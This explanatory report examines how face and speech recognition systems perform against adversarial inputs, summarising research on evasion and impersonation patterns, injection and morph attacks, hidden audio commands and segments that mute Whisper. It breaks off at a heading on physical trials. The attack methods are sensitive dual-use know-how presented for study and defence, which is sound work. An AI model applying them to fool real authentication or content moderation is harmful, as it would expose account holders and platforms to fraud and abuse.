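# Do facial and speech recognition systems in use withstand adversarial inputs?

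## How face and speech recognition work and how their accuracy is reported

Face recognition automatically compares images of faces, either to check that a person is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or into commands for a machine. Voice authentication, also called speaker verification, uses the sound of a voice to decide whether a speaker is who they claim to be. All of these technologies run on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large collections of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

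Face and speech recognition systems are in everyday use. Phones unlock when they recognise the owner's face. Banks open accounts remotely by asking applicants to photograph an identity document and then themselves. Border gates and kiosks compare travellers with their passport or visa photos, and police forces search mugshot collections for faces seen in camera footage. Voice assistants follow spoken commands to control lights, send messages and buy things. Telephone banking services use speech recognition to identify what a caller wants, and some use voice authentication to check who is calling.

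Vendors sell face and speech recognition systems on their accuracy with ordinary users, which is high. An adversarial input is one that someone has made or altered to make the system err. Such inputs range from the crude, such as a printed photo held up to a camera, to the elaborate, such as a recording that a computer has adjusted value by value. Whether the accuracy carries over to them depends partly on what the published figures measure.

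### From a face to a decision

Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from several hundred developers, describes the usual steps in *Face Recognition* (2026). A detector finds the face in the camera image. An alignment step turns, scales and crops it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the result into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the face. In training, developers adjust the network until two photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The system compares the new embedding with one from enrolment, when the user first registered or submitted a passport photo, and produces a single number, the similarity score.

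One common score is the cosine similarity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, define it as the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

It comes to 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and to about 0 when they have nothing in common.

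If the score reaches a threshold T, the system declares a match. The system's owner chooses T, which Grother treats as a policy decision. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more rightful users. Scores mean little without their threshold, because every developer uses a different scale. In one of Grother's examples, two algorithms, from 2024 and 2025, compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One returned 6803.72 and the other 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than 1 in 2 million comparisons of different people would score that high. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same pair, so a ranking of current algorithms is a poor guide to systems installed a decade ago.

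None of these steps checks that a living person is in front of the camera. A photograph of Alice gives an embedding close to Alice's because the developers trained the network to do that. Many unattended systems therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present at capture. In some checks, the user has to respond to a prompt, for instance by turning their head. Others examine the image for traces of paper, a screen or a mask. The standards' term for detecting such props is "presentation attack detection". The liveness check and the matcher have separate errors, and an impostor has to get past both.

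Phones, passport gates and account-opening apps use one-to-one matching, or verification, in which the user claims an identity and the system compares a new image with one stored image. In one-to-many matching, or identification, there is no claimed identity to check, so the system compares the new image with a whole gallery. Grother describes two ways of running such a search. A system for investigators can return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low their scores, and leave the decision to a human reviewer. A system that works without human review returns only candidates who score above the threshold.

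Each comparison in a gallery search is another chance for a false match. Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of strangers, and the comparisons are independent. If it searches a gallery of one million people for someone not in it, the probability of returning at least one wrong name is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Searches without human review therefore need much stricter thresholds than unlocking a phone does.

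### From sound to text

A microphone delivers a waveform, a series of numbers that trace the air pressure, commonly 16,000 per second. Most systems cut this series into short overlapping slices and compute how much energy each slice holds at each frequency. These values, called features, form a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. A network called the encoder turns the features into a sequence of embeddings, and a decoder turns those into text.

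Decoders differ in how much they rely on knowledge of likely word sequences. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems and finds the lowest error rates in those with transformer decoders. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, writes the transcript piece by piece, using the words it has already produced. Some of these decoders are complete language models first trained on large amounts of text. Simpler decoders, which label the slices of sound more directly, are many times faster but somewhat less accurate. Knowledge of likely word sequences helps a decoder transcribe mumbled words, but it can also make a wrong transcript read as smoothly as a correct one, which leaves the reader no sign of the error.

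Many products share parts, so a weakness in a shared encoder may turn up in several products at once. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard build on Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

In a voice assistant, a separate program acts on the transcript. Speech recognition does not check who is speaking, so anyone who can get sound to the microphone can give commands unless the maker adds voice authentication. Voice authentication works much more like face verification than like transcription. A network turns the voice into an embedding, and the system compares it with an enrolled one and applies a threshold. NIST tests this technology under a separate programme for one-to-one voice comparison. An attacker could try to fool it with a recording of the account holder, as they could try to fool a face matcher with a photograph. A bank that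 authenticates callers by voice also has no control over their microphones.

### The error rates and their current values

Two rates describe a matcher, for faces and voices alike. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes both as functions of the threshold:

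FMR(T) = different-person comparisons that score T or more / all different-person comparisons

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons that score below T / all same-person comparisons

Raising the match threshold T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so adjusting T can make either rate look good on its own. In its tables, NIST therefore fixes the false match rate as a test setting, for example at 1 in 100,000, and ranks algorithms by the resulting false non-match rate.

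*FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by the vendor Neurotechnology, restates NIST's results as of 19 October 2026 and gives the best and the median developer for each kind of image. The table lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers, though not all have a result in every test.

| Images compared | False match rate fixed at | Best false non-match rate | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
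| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers NIST's updates of 6 October and 6 November 2026, gives the same leading values for the first three rows. For kiosks it reports 3.72% at a false match rate of 1 in a million, so the two accounts differ on both the false match rate and the result. In both accounts, the best algorithm turns away three or four in every hundred legitimate travellers at an unattended kiosk, where people look down and the light is poor. When it compares a visa photo with a border officer's photo, it turns away one or two in a thousand.

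The 0.14% error rate describes only two developers' algorithms, and the others vary in accuracy. From 30 November 2026, NIST admits new developers to its one-to-many test only if one of their algorithms achieves a false non-match rate of 2.5% or less on the visa and border photos, at a false match rate of 1 in a million. About three in ten algorithms with a result on that test do not meet this threshold, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

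NIST tests searches at a fixed error rate, where 3 in 1,000 searches for people absent from the gallery wrongly return somebody, and counts how often a search misses a person who is in the gallery. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* reports that in the September 2026 results, the newcomer TrueSight Laboratories missed 0.05% of the time in a gallery of 1.6 million people and 0.06% in one of 3 million, though its standing slipped in larger galleries.

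Speech recognition has a different measure. The word error rate counts the words that the system replaced, dropped or added, and divides by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example in which a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "cat is on the big mat". The system has dropped one word, replaced one and added one, so it made 3 errors in 6 words, an error rate of 50%. Before counting errors, the testers remove differences in spelling, punctuation and number format, so that "twenty-five" and "25" count as the same.

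The 2026 table in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranks a service from Alibaba Cloud first, with a word error rate of 1.7%. ElevenLabs' newest model has a rate of 1.9%, Microsoft's 2.0%, OpenAI's GPT Transcribe 3.3% and Amazon Transcribe 4.1%. The test uses about eight hours of audio. Speech of the kind people direct at voice agents counts for half the score, and parliamentary speeches and corporate earnings calls make up the rest. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark* reported that at the start of the year an earlier ElevenLabs model had an error rate of 1.6%, or about one wrong word in sixty, on the voice-agent part alone.

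Srivastav and colleagues report higher figures. As of 27 March 2026, their best average was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on long recordings. The two sources use different recordings, and Artificial Analysis also corrected faulty reference transcripts in two of its three test sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. Scores can also vary with the service that hosts a model. Artificial Analysis lists Whisper Large v3 at 4.1% with one hosting company and 10.1% with another. Customers use the whole service, and a test of the model alone may miss faults or protections that the service adds.

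### Why these figures leave attacks out

The different-person comparisons in NIST's tests pair photographs of two people of the same sex, neither of whom is trying to look like the other. Testers call these comparisons "zero-effort". The false match rate therefore measures only how often the system would accept a stranger by accident.

If a thief holds up a good photograph of a phone's owner, the matcher is comparing two images of the same person, and the better it is at recognising that face, the more reliably it accepts the photograph. Tightening the threshold to accept 1 stranger in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 does almost nothing to stop this attack, which only the liveness check can block. Grother rates face images as easy to steal, from social media, corporate websites or a snapshot in the street, and fingerprints and irises as difficult.

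The recognition rankings don't cover that liveness check. NIST split its face testing into two programmes, one for recognising identity and one for analysing images, and tests of attack detection belong to the second. A developer can therefore lead the recognition rankings without entering the second programme. Grother's slides also treat recognition accuracy and attacks separately. Asked how accurate face recognition is, Grother answers that a search succeeds 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Attacks are listed among the caveats that follow, along with twins and covered faces.

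The average false match rate can understate the risk from an impostor who chooses a victim they resemble, even if the impostor forges nothing. Apple says the chance that a random stranger can unlock a phone with Face ID is less than 1 in 1,000,000, but higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Grother reports that one algorithm's false match rate, at a single fixed threshold, ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550 among men aged 20 to 35, depending on where they were born.

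Unusual images can also raise the error rate. When Grother compares images of only 32 by 24 pixels, pairs of different people sometimes receive high scores, and the false match rate rises. Grother advises keeping anomalous inputs away from the network altogether. The small images, though not designed to deceive, show that a threshold tuned on good photographs no longer gives the expected false match rate on other kinds of input, which an attacker can supply.

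The word error rate used to report speech recognition accuracy counts every word equally, regardless of how much an error matters. Suppose a caller tells a bank's assistant, "Please send the rent for this month from my main account to Martin and then read me the new balance." If the system writes "Marvin" instead of "Martin", the rent goes to the wrong person, but only one of the 20 words is wrong. The error rate is 5%, which would pass for decent on a public leaderboard. It would be the same if the system had garbled only "please".

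*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares word error rate with accuracy on critical values, which are details that must be exactly right, such as phone numbers, file paths and command options. The test used 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 of these values. Two well-known models both had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87.31% of the critical values and the other 78.81%. None of the recordings had been altered to cause errors. An attacker would target the critical word, and a single adversarial clip in eight hours of test audio would barely change the average word error rate, even if the system got every word of the clip wrong.

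### The kinds of attack

An attacker may try to fool a face or voice matcher through impersonation or evasion. Impersonation is getting accepted as a particular other person, which requires a score above the threshold for that person. Evasion, or dodging, is avoiding being recognised as oneself, which requires only a score below the threshold. Evasion is usually easier, because many changes to a face or voice make it less like the original, but few make it resemble a particular stranger's. An attacker targeting speech recognition aims for false transcription, in which the system writes down words that nobody said or misses words that somebody said. In the most worrying version, a person in the room hears only music or noise while a voice assistant receives a command.

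Studies report an attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues define as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts with adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered by optimisation against a model. Each study sets its own definition of success. A 90% rate for evasion is a very different result from a 90% rate for impersonation, and either figure means little without the threshold, the target and the conditions.

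Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Wang and colleagues consider white-box access often unrealistic against real systems. The usual workaround, they write, is to compute the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. White-box access is more realistic for speech recognition, since 74 of the 86 systems that Srivastav and colleagues list are open source, and much of what a white-box attacker needs is therefore public for any product built on one of them.

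Finally, attacks differ in where they enter the system. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something in front of a real sensor, such as a photo, a mask or specially patterned glasses before a camera, or a loudspeaker playing a recording near a microphone. The adversarial pattern or sound has to keep working despite the effects of printing, lighting, distance and echo. An injection attack bypasses the sensor, for example with software that imitates the phone's camera and delivers a prepared video. The attacker then controls every pixel, and checks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen find nothing, so the defender has to verify that the images come from a genuine camera. Some speech services, such as transcription services, accept audio files from strangers, so an attacker can submit adversarial audio without breaking in.

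An attacker can also target a face system through the stored picture. A morph blends two faces into an image that resembles both people. In the case Grother describes, an applicant prints a morph and posts it to a passport office that accepts photos from the public. The resulting passport is genuine, and the other person in the morph may be able to travel on it. The border camera works as intended and photographs a real, living face.

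### What repetition does to the odds

Attackers can try again. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in six tries with probability 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. If six honest strangers each try once against a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9999^6, or about 0.06%. It would take about 6,300 such strangers to reach the attacker's 47%.

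The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which sometimes overstates the attacker's chances. If a mask fails because its colour is wrong for the camera, it will probably fail five more times, and the overall chance of success stays near 10%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula gives. Limiting the number of attempts helps by reducing n, which is why phones ask for a passcode after a few failures. Limits help less when the attacker does not care whose account opens. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time, tried once on each of 1,000 accounts, opens ten on average, and no account records more than one failure.

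When someone is trying to evade recognition, repeated attempts help the system's operator instead. A person with a 90% chance of fooling any one police camera has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of passing six independent cameras unrecognised. The same 90% success rate would be alarming at a single passport gate, where the person has to fool the system only once.

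## Digital attacks on models in the laboratory

In most published attacks, researchers feed a file directly to a model, without a camera, microphone or liveness check in between. They can repeat the experiment thousands of times and count the errors. The setting is artificial, but it gives the cleanest measurement of how much a small, deliberate change to a face image or a recording can alter a model's output.

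### Average error and worst-case error

A false match rate or a word error rate is an average over inputs that nobody chose in order to cause an error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set this average beside the quantity that matters under attack. Take a model with parameters θ, an input x and its correct answer y. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Developers train a model to have a low expected loss, which is the average over inputs as they naturally occur:

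expected loss = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

An attacker adds a change δ to the input. The change has to come from a set S of allowed changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount ε. If the attacker finds the most damaging change for every input, the average becomes

expected maximum loss = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A classifier's worst-case error rate under attack is at least as high as its ordinary error rate, since the attacker can always leave the input alone, and it can be much higher. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the test images wrong. When they let every pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read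 the digits. The most damaging change can be calculated exactly for a model this simple, so 99% is the true worst case under that limit.

Nobody can do the same calculation for a large neural network. An attack may miss the most harmful change, so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and its failure does not prove that an input is safe. To test how close attacks come to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues searched for harmful changes from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, which suggests that the usual methods find changes almost as harmful as any method of their type can find. The test images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs of objects, so the finding may not apply to faces or speech.

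The choice of S, the set of allowed changes, matters too. Limiting how much each pixel can change represents an attacker who wants to avoid notice. That limit excludes patterned glasses, which replace some pixels entirely, so a model that does well under a pixel limit may still fail against them.

### How small changes add up

A colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

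score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 37,632

Suppose all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and somebody changes each of the n numbers by the same small amount ε. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, every change raises the score, and the total increase is n × ε × m. If a coin toss decides each sign, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical (root-mean-square) total is only √n × ε × m. The worst-case change therefore moves the score √n times (about 194 times) as far as random noise of the same size per pixel.

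Suppose, for example, that changing one value by one brightness level out of 255 moves the score by 0.0001, and that a photograph scores 1.0 above the threshold. Random noise of one level in every value typically moves the score by about 0.02, about a fiftieth of that margin. The worst-case change of one level in every value moves it by almost 3.8, more than enough to cross the threshold, and a viewer would struggle to see the change.

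Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They also tested whether adding random noise to the training data protects a model. A neural network trained on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. If a vendor shows that a matcher works on grainy photographs, that is therefore little evidence that it withstands an attacker.

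The factor of 194 is an upper limit for this kind of model, reached when all the weights have the same size. It falls to about 155 if the weights follow a bell curve. The example also leaves out how far a typical image lies from the threshold. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small change can alter a linear classifier's decision if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. A model with thousands of inputs could still be safe if its ordinary scores were far enough from the threshold.

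The largest omission is that deep networks have no fixed weight for each pixel. The gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input value, takes the place of the weights, but it shifts as the input changes, so it is valid only near the current input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives the same square-root law for nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary between two answers is nearly flat around the image. On images, an attack often succeeds with a single step along the gradient, and the 89.4% above comes from such a step. On speech, one step is usually not enough. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that one step could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, so they had to recompute the gradient many times.

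Researchers still disagree about why deep networks have such sensitive directions, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they propose that networks pack more features into their internal representations than there is room for, so the features interfere with one another. Their evidence comes from toy models and one image classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites 2019 work against another explanation, that models fail only on inputs unlike their training data. It considers this explanation incomplete because adversarial examples also occur among inputs that resemble the training data. Knowing the cause matters for building better models, but the attacks need only the gradient.

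### Moving a face embedding

A face matcher compares embeddings, so the attacker works on the similarity score directly. Write f for the network, x for the attacker's photograph, r for the attacker's own enrolled picture and v for the victim's. The two aims are then

evasion: make similarity( f(x + δ), f(r) ) as low as possible

impersonation: make similarity( f(x + δ), f(v) ) as high as possible

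with no value in δ larger than ε in either direction. With the full model in hand, the attacker computes the gradient of the similarity, moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats until the score crosses the threshold.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports three evasion attacks on ArcFace, a widely used open model. The strongest attack lowered the average similarity between an altered photograph and its original from 1 to −0.58, which is below the normal similarity between photographs of two unrelated people.

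Impersonation results depend heavily on how well the model separates strangers without an attack. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tests an attack that places a computed pattern over part of the face. The pattern raised the attackers' average similarity to their targets from 66% to 77% on one network, ResNet50, and from 18% to 48% on another, FaceNet. Although the increase was much larger on FaceNet, the attack crossed the threshold for success in 27% of trials there, compared with 54% on ResNet50.

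*Adv-TGD* (2026), a paper on impersonation with generated images, also reports how often four face recognition models accepted unaltered photographs as the target. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 13.6% and averaged 4.31%, or about one in 23. A border system with a false match rate of one in a million has a far stricter threshold, so an altered image that just passes in the laboratory may fall well short of it.

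Strict thresholds do not rule out impersonation, though. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack at high-security thresholds that generates a complete face image whose embedding is close to the victim's, even when a person would see little resemblance. When the attacker had full access to the model, 76.83% of attempts succeeded.

### Hiding a sentence in a recording

Speech recognition is harder to steer than a face matcher, because the attacker usually wants a particular sentence and the model builds its transcript from many small decisions. DeepSpeech, the open model that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2018, cuts each second of sound into 50 slices and gives every letter a probability in each slice. The same phrase can spread over the slices in many ways, with letters held for longer or shorter. The probability of a phrase t is the sum over all of them, and the loss is

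loss(x, t) = −log P(t | x)

It is small when the model considers t a likely transcript of the recording x. Developers normally minimise this loss by adjusting the model, with t as the correct transcript. Carlini and Wagner kept the model fixed, set t to a sentence of their choice and adjusted the recording. They searched for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t)

under a limit on the loudness of δ. The constant c sets how much the search cares about the target sentence compared with keeping the change small. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the loudness limit and continued until it failed.

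Researchers took 100 clips from a public collection of recorded speech and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, meaning that the system's transcript matched the target letter for letter. On average the added sound was 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak amplitude was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. One example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card.

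The amount of distortion needed was different for other targets. Getting the model to transcribe classical music as a sentence required an added sound 20 decibels below the music, or a tenth of its peak amplitude. Getting it to transcribe nothing from a spoken recording took much less distortion, more than 45 decibels below the recording.

Random noise too weak to disturb the transcript of an ordinary recording destroyed the hidden sentence in the altered ones. Withstanding such noise required a perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and withstanding MP3 compression required one about 15 decibels louder. The quietest perturbations, 38 decibels below the recording, worked only with a simplified decoder. With the fuller decoder, which weighs several candidate transcripts, the output came closer to the target sentence but did not match it. An attacker who knows the whole network can therefore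 still fail if the decoding step after it changes.

These results are now eight years old, and much larger models have replaced DeepSpeech. But most attacks on speech recognition are still based on the same method.

### Attacks without access to the model

An outsider cannot compute the gradient of a model on someone else's server, but can query it with slightly different images, read the similarity scores and keep the changes that help. Testing the 37,632 values of a face crop one at a time would take 37,632 queries for a single step, so attackers restrict the search to simpler patterns. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a symmetrical grey pattern for the forehead from soft blobs, repeatedly adding the blob that lowered the score most. About 10,000 queries to ArcFace gave them a pattern that also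 worked against FaceNet, which they had never queried.

That search needs the exact similarity score and thousands of attempts, which many products don't allow. For example, a phone may report only whether the input matched and limit the number of attempts.

The other option is to optimise the input against a substitute model and then transfer it to the target, which requires no queries to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often respond to the same patterns. Attackers improve their chances by optimising against several substitutes at once. *Adv-TGD* uses three substitutes and keeps a fourth model as the unseen target.

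Transfer is unreliable because the optimisation also exploits quirks of the substitute model that the target does not share. The attack in *Breaking High Confidence* had access to one model and succeeded in 32.63% to 89.27% of attempts on three others. On two of those three, it succeeded more often than on the model it had access to, which the paper attributes to how unevenly each model spreads faces over its embedding space. An attacker cannot be sure in advance where in that range a particular target will fall.

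The outcome also varies with the face. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) notes that transfer attacks consistently fail on some face images, whichever of two methods produced the adversarial version. Repeating the same approach on those faces adds little, so the paper proposes querying the target for similarity scores instead.

### How the crop can spoil an attack

An attacker may also not know how the system detects, crops and resizes the face before passing it to the model. To isolate the effect of these steps, Croft and colleagues used ArcFace both to compute the attacks and as the target, and varied only the image preparation. They tested 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with seven face detectors, four resizing methods and three evasion attacks.

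When the attacker and the target used the same face detector, practically every attack succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%, even though the recognition model was the same. Detectors crop faces differently, some tightly around the features and some with hair and background, so a perturbation fitted to one crop is shifted and rescaled in another.

The loss varied widely. The 22% came from attacks computed with the detectors MediaPipe and Centerface and then tested on a system using the OpenCV detector. Attacks computed with OpenCV's crops succeeded at least 90% of the time against all the other detectors. In the one case that the researchers analysed statistically, the difference in crops explained only a small part of the variation (R² = 0.15). The resizing method made little difference, except that one attack barely changed the embedding when computed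 with the crudest method.

Even when the attacker has the right detector, the attack is weakened because the perturbation slightly moves the box that the detector draws, so the system crops the altered photograph differently from the original. Accounting for this changed the strongest attack's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30.

An attacker can plan for an unknown crop by optimising over many crops at once. This raised one attack's success rate against the OpenCV system from 66% to 90%. However, Croft and colleagues drew the crops used in optimising from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so an attacker facing a company's private detector might gain less.

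The threshold in this study accepted 5% of strangers, far more than any security product would. A threshold this loose makes it easier to impersonate someone but harder to evade recognition, which was the aim here. A stricter system would probably have failed to recognise even more of the altered photographs.

### A competition with unseen attacks

Researchers who invent an attack usually also choose the models they test it on. A 2025 competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics separated the two roles. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, describes how the organisers computed attacks on ArcFace and ran them against systems that other teams had built to resist attack. The teams received examples of ten attack methods for training. The final test used four methods, three of them new to the teams, on good-quality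 photographs similar to those in visa applications. It consisted of 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts.

The winning system had an equal error rate of 4.11% on clean images. This is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Under attack it rose to 25.93%. The breakdown by attack shows where the errors came from:

| Attack | Aim | Success against the winner | Success against the runner-up |
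|---|---|---|---|
| Black grid drawn over the face | Evasion | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Most significant bits of pixel values altered | Evasion | 81.8% | 99.95% |
| Gradient attack in local patches | Evasion | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Gradient attack over several image scales | Evasion | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| Gradient attack in local patches | Impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| Gradient attack over several image scales | Impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% |

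The two crude attacks, which use no gradient and leave obvious marks on the picture, were the most effective. The winner's only special protection was to blur each image slightly before recognising it, which disrupts finely tuned pixel patterns but cannot remove a black grid. The threat from a grid over the face depends on the setting, since a border officer or an automatic image-quality check would probably reject such a picture.

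With the same gradient method, evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation for both teams in the table. Tremoço and colleagues say that evasion was more damaging across all teams, but their figures for the last-placed system show the opposite (41% for evasion and 47% for impersonation with either gradient method). Its developers had trained that system on adversarial examples, and it could barely tell people apart even on clean images, where its equal error rate was 39%.

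In a second track, teams had to detect altered images rather than recognise the faces in them. The winning detector missed 0.19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean images. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of the clean images but missed 8.73% of the attacks, largely because it was poor at detecting the grid. The organisers computed every attack without knowing the detectors, and an attacker who could test images against a detector might evade it more often.

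The competition's results are better evidence about academic models than about products. Even before any attack, the winner's error rate of about 4% was far above those of the best algorithms in NIST's tests. More accurate systems might resist attacks better, or they might share the same sensitive directions. The competition included no commercial systems, so it could not settle the question.

### Silencing and confusing Whisper

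Recent attacks on speech recognition mostly target OpenAI's Whisper, which stops transcribing when it produces a special end-of-text marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) optimised a noise-like segment, 0.64 seconds long, to make Whisper produce this marker before any words. They placed the same "universal" segment in front of every recording, so an attacker could prepare it in advance without knowing what anyone would say.

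The researchers made one segment for each of eight versions of Whisper. On audiobook recordings not used in the optimisation, the segments produced an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The segments also worked on more than 90% of clips from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. Most of the failures were long recordings, and even their transcripts were missing more than a third of the words.

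The same segments did not work against other versions of Whisper. A segment made for the smallest version silenced the larger ones in 0.0% of cases, and one made for the medium version did no better on the smaller ones. Raina and colleagues explain this convincingly: every version has to learn the real sound of a word such as "zoo", but the end marker has no sound, so each version links it to an arbitrary region of its own sound space. Optimising one segment against several versions at once helped only in part. A segment optimised on four English versions silenced two of them more than 95% of the time and never silenced the other two. The experiments left out Whisper's largest version, so they do not show whether any segment can silence it.

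Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the sound less noticeable. On two small versions of Whisper, a segment with a quarter of the amplitude and about two-thirds of the length still worked. They then relaxed the goal from an empty transcript to one that ends within the first few words. In one comparison, this produced more empty transcripts on the smallest version (98% against 80% for the original goal) but far fewer on the other (23% against 95%), where the optimisation had not settled when they stopped.

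Their evidence for partial suppression is weak. Most results come from single runs, and one table lists 99.5% empty transcripts next to an average length of 123 words, which cannot both be right. They also judged audibility by amplitude and length instead of asking listeners. Their clearest result is that segments made for one size of Whisper had practically no effect on the other, which matches the earlier result.

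Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, got much better transfer by altering speech features instead of adding noise to the waveform. These features describe how a recording sounds at a more abstract level. They convert the recording into features, change them slightly, and turn them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates speech from such features. The optimisation makes the correct transcript as unlikely as possible for one small version of Whisper, and further terms in the loss keep the voice natural.

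The word error rate on that version rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same recordings gave error rates of 52.96% on the large version of Whisper and, on two models with a different architecture, 39.80% (HuBERT) and 42.12% (Wav2Vec2). Recordings that went through the same process without the attack term had an error rate of only 6.6%, so rebuilding the speech with the vocoder did not cause the increase.

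People could still understand the altered recordings. Ten volunteers transcribed them with an error rate of 5.47% and judged 86% of the clips indistinguishable from the originals.

The difference in transfer fits the explanation for the muting attack. Models trained on human speech must rely to some extent on the same features of spoken words, so an attack on those features can affect many models. However, this attack only makes the transcript wrong and does not let the attacker choose the new words, as Carlini and Wagner's did. It could therefore ruin the record of a meeting but not order a payment. Liao and colleagues did not test any commercial transcription services, which they name as a gap.

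### From a file to a working system

These experiments all show that small changes to ordinary inputs can cause serious errors, even in models with excellent average accuracy. How much that matters in practice depends first on who supplies the file. People who post photographs online can alter them beforehand to keep face search engines from recognising the people in them, and some of the evasion attacks that Croft and colleagues tested were designed for this purpose. Raina and colleagues raise the risk that someone uploading a video with hate speech could add a muting segment before the sound to get it past automatic moderation. In such cases the attacker submits exactly the values that the optimisation produced, but still doesn't know the model or how it prepares its inputs, and has to contend with any compression that the platform applies.

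Phones, passport gates and voice assistants capture their own images and audio, so an attacker must either bypass the sensor with an injection attack or use a pattern that still works after the sensor has captured it. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. The digital face attacks did not have to pass a camera or a liveness check, so their success rates do not measure how often an attacker could get such an image into a working system.

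## Physical trials with cameras, loudspeakers and people

Researchers measure how well attacks work through a real camera or microphone by having people wear computed patterns in front of a camera, or by playing altered recordings in a room. These trials are closer to real use than tests on files, but they are slow to run. Most therefore involve no more than a few dozen people, and nearly all use research models.

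### What a printer and a camera do to a pattern

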